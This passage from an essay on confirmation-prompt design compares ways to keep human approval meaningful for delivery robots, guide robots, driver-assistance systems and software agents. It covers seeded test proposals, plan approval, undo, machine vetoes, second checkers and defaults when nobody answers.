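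The prompt should include the camera image that prompted the request as well as a summary. An operator who reads "unknown object ahead" learns little, but a picture may show at once that the object is a plastic bag. If glare hides a car from the camera, a second camera at a different angle or a microphone would help more than a longer explanation.

Explanations can also make people check less. An operator who reads "Road clear, 99 per cent certain" has a reason to say yes without looking. The designer could show the picture first and reveal the robot's estimate only after the operator has answered. The evidence for these designs is the mistakes people have made without them, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which some operators see the reasons and others don't.

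### Fewer prompts, and some with a known answer

Removing unnecessary prompts should reduce habituation, but that may not be enough, since people in Yan's experiment were no more likely to refuse an action when they saw fewer prompts.

Changing a prompt's appearance or moving its buttons can stop people from clicking the same spot by habit. But people may get used to the changes, and an unfamiliar layout slows them down in an emergency. Neither change helps someone who reads every word and agrees because they trust the machine.

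A company could instead mix in test proposals that the operator should refuse, as Anthropic did in its coding study. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a robot's real proposals is unsafe. An operator might never see one, so they have little reason to look for one. If the company makes 1 in 50 proposals a test, the operator should expect to refuse one fairly often.

The company would also learn the catch rate. If an operator caught about half of 100 tests, the company would know the rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The company would have to make the tests look like real crossings, because otherwise operators could learn to spot the tests and still miss real dangers. About 2 per cent of operators' questions would be tests.

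Such tests suit remote operators, whose screens can show a recorded street while the robot waits safely, but showing a driver a lorry that isn't there would be reckless. It is uncertain whether tests would make operators more careful. Yan's participants saw bad proposals often and caught far more of them than Anthropic's testers did, but the difference may have had other causes.

### Approving a plan

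A product can also ask less often by having the person approve a whole plan at the start. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, although this doesn't prove they check plans better.

Approving a plan works for decisions that will still be right when the product carries them out. An operator can look at a delivery robot's route in the morning and tell the robot to cross at the zebra crossing instead of at the bend further down the road. But the operator can't know then whether a car will be coming at three in the afternoon, so the robot has to judge the traffic itself or ask again when it gets there.

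The product also needs to ask again if the plan changes. If roadworks close the zebra crossing, approval of the original route shouldn't count as permission to cross at the bend. Similarly, a software agent shouldn't treat approval to tidy one folder as permission to delete another. But someone has to decide how much a plan can change before it needs new approval, and if the limit is too strict, the constant prompts will return.

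### Undo where the product can reverse the action

Undo reduces the harm from mistakes people miss, though it doesn't help them catch mistakes beforehand. Suppose each wrong deletion by an agent causes a loss of 1,000 units. If users catch 13.6 per cent of these mistakes at a prompt, the average loss falls to 864. If the agent instead moves files to a recycle bin, and users recover 80 per cent of the wrongly deleted ones without further loss, the average falls to 200 with no prompt.

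The 80 per cent is invented, and the real figure depends on how often people notice the mistake before the bin is emptied. A missing holiday photograph may go unnoticed for years. Keeping old versions also takes storage, and may preserve private data the user wanted gone.

A short delay can serve a similar purpose for actions that can't be undone. An email program can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it, so the user has time to cancel it.

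### A machine veto on an unsafe yes

A person's approval can be wrong when they give it, or become wrong a few seconds later. A product can protect against both by checking again just before it acts and refusing if it detects a danger. UN Regulation 171 requires this for lane changes, and a guide dog does the same when it refuses to step in front of a car.

The best experimental evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' simulated guide robot, which completed many more walks without a collision when it filtered out dangerous movements. The improvement was smaller with noisy sensors. Avoiding obstacles is also easier than predicting traffic.

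If a product requests confirmation because its own assessment is uncertain, the designer has to decide which uncertainties a person is allowed to resolve. A robot might be designed to proceed when an operator confirms that a motionless object is a plastic bag, but not when the operator says the road is clear while the robot's sensors detect something moving towards it.

The drawback is that the robot will sometimes stay stopped when it could safely move. The operator then needs another way to move it, such as driving it by remote control at walking pace. This should take more effort than pressing "go" a second time, or operators will learn to press twice.

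### A second check

A company could also require a second person to approve the riskiest actions. The second approval adds little if both people rely on the same poor information and miss the same dangers.

The evidence so far is disappointing. In the cockpit research that Olson cites, second crew members caught relatively few errors, and Anthropic's testers would have added almost nothing to its automated checker.

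A second check is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the first. A roadside camera might show a car that the robot's camera can't see, and a blind traveller might hear one. If the second checker is a person, they should answer without knowing the first answer. Even then, each may take less care because they know someone else is checking. Two people also cost about twice as much as one, so a company might use a second person only for rare questions, such as whether to pass a vehicle that could be a school bus.

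### What to do when nobody answers

All these designs need a rule for what the product does when the person doesn't respond. Waiting is usually the safest choice for a robot at a kerb, but the right choice can change once it starts to move. The defaults below are judgements, and the last column gives the main risk that remains.

| Situation when no answer comes | Reasonable default | Remaining risk |
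|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot at the kerb | Wait, then look for another route | A late parcel |
| Delivery robot in the road | Go to the kerb it can reach soonest, if the way is clear | A car it has not detected |
| Guide robot and user halfway across | Keep going to the far side unless something blocks the way | A car that neither has noticed |
| Level 2 car on a motorway | Sound stronger alerts, then slow down and call for help | A crash from behind |
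| Software agent about to send an email | Save it as a draft | A missed deadline |

Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a road 9 metres wide at 1.5 metres per second when it loses its connection. Two seconds into the crossing, it is 3 metres from the kerb it left and could get back in about two seconds or finish in four. Four seconds in, finishing is quicker. The designer has to decide in advance at what point the robot should finish crossing rather than turn back, because the operator can't make that choice once the connection has dropped. A guide robot should turn back less readily, since turning round can disorient its user.

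Confirmation is harder to design for green lights. Tesla's car stops at a green light if the driver doesn't confirm, which protects against a driver who isn't watching but may surprise the driver behind. A car with good attention monitoring could continue if the driver was watching the road, and otherwise sound an alert and slow down gradually. This would cause fewer unexpected stops, but drivers who were looking at the road without thinking would no longer have to confirm.

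Switching off without warning is a particularly bad default because a driver who doesn't notice may think the car is still steering. IIHS found that Volvo's Pilot Assist did this when the driver unfastened the seat belt, and that the BMW system and one of the Nissan systems did it when the driver disabled a key safety feature. In an emergency slowdown, IIHS wants the car to keep steering until the driver has taken over, and only then lock the driver out of the system.

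### Will people switch it off?

The main objection to stricter monitoring is that it annoys people, who then stop using the product or disable the check. False alarms, which were common with Autopilot, add to the annoyance. Of the nine lockouts in which researchers could see the driver's hands, eight began with at least one hand on the wheel. A sensor that detects touch would avoid many of these alerts, although it still wouldn't detect whether the driver was watching the road.

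Drivers seem to tolerate some reminders. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed regular users of GM, Nissan and Tesla systems for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. Many found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. Drivers in the 2022 IIHS survey said they preferred partial automation with appropriate safeguards. But in the cooperative steering survey, only 13 to 18 per cent of owners preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66 to 76 per cent preferred to let the system handle things.

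How much the objection matters depends on what people switch off. A driver who gets annoyed and turns off partial automation has to drive the car themselves. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 that the institute's data show no benefit from technology such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring, so the driver may lose convenience but not safety. Automatic emergency braking does prevent crashes, and IIHS wants carmakers to stop drivers from switching it off while partial automation is on.

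The objection to strict checks is stronger for software agents, because an annoyed user can often switch off the prompts and leave the agent running, as many of Claude Code's users do. A blind traveller who gives up on a guide robot that keeps refusing to cross may make fewer journeys. For these products, a check that people will leave on may prevent more harm than a stricter one they disable.
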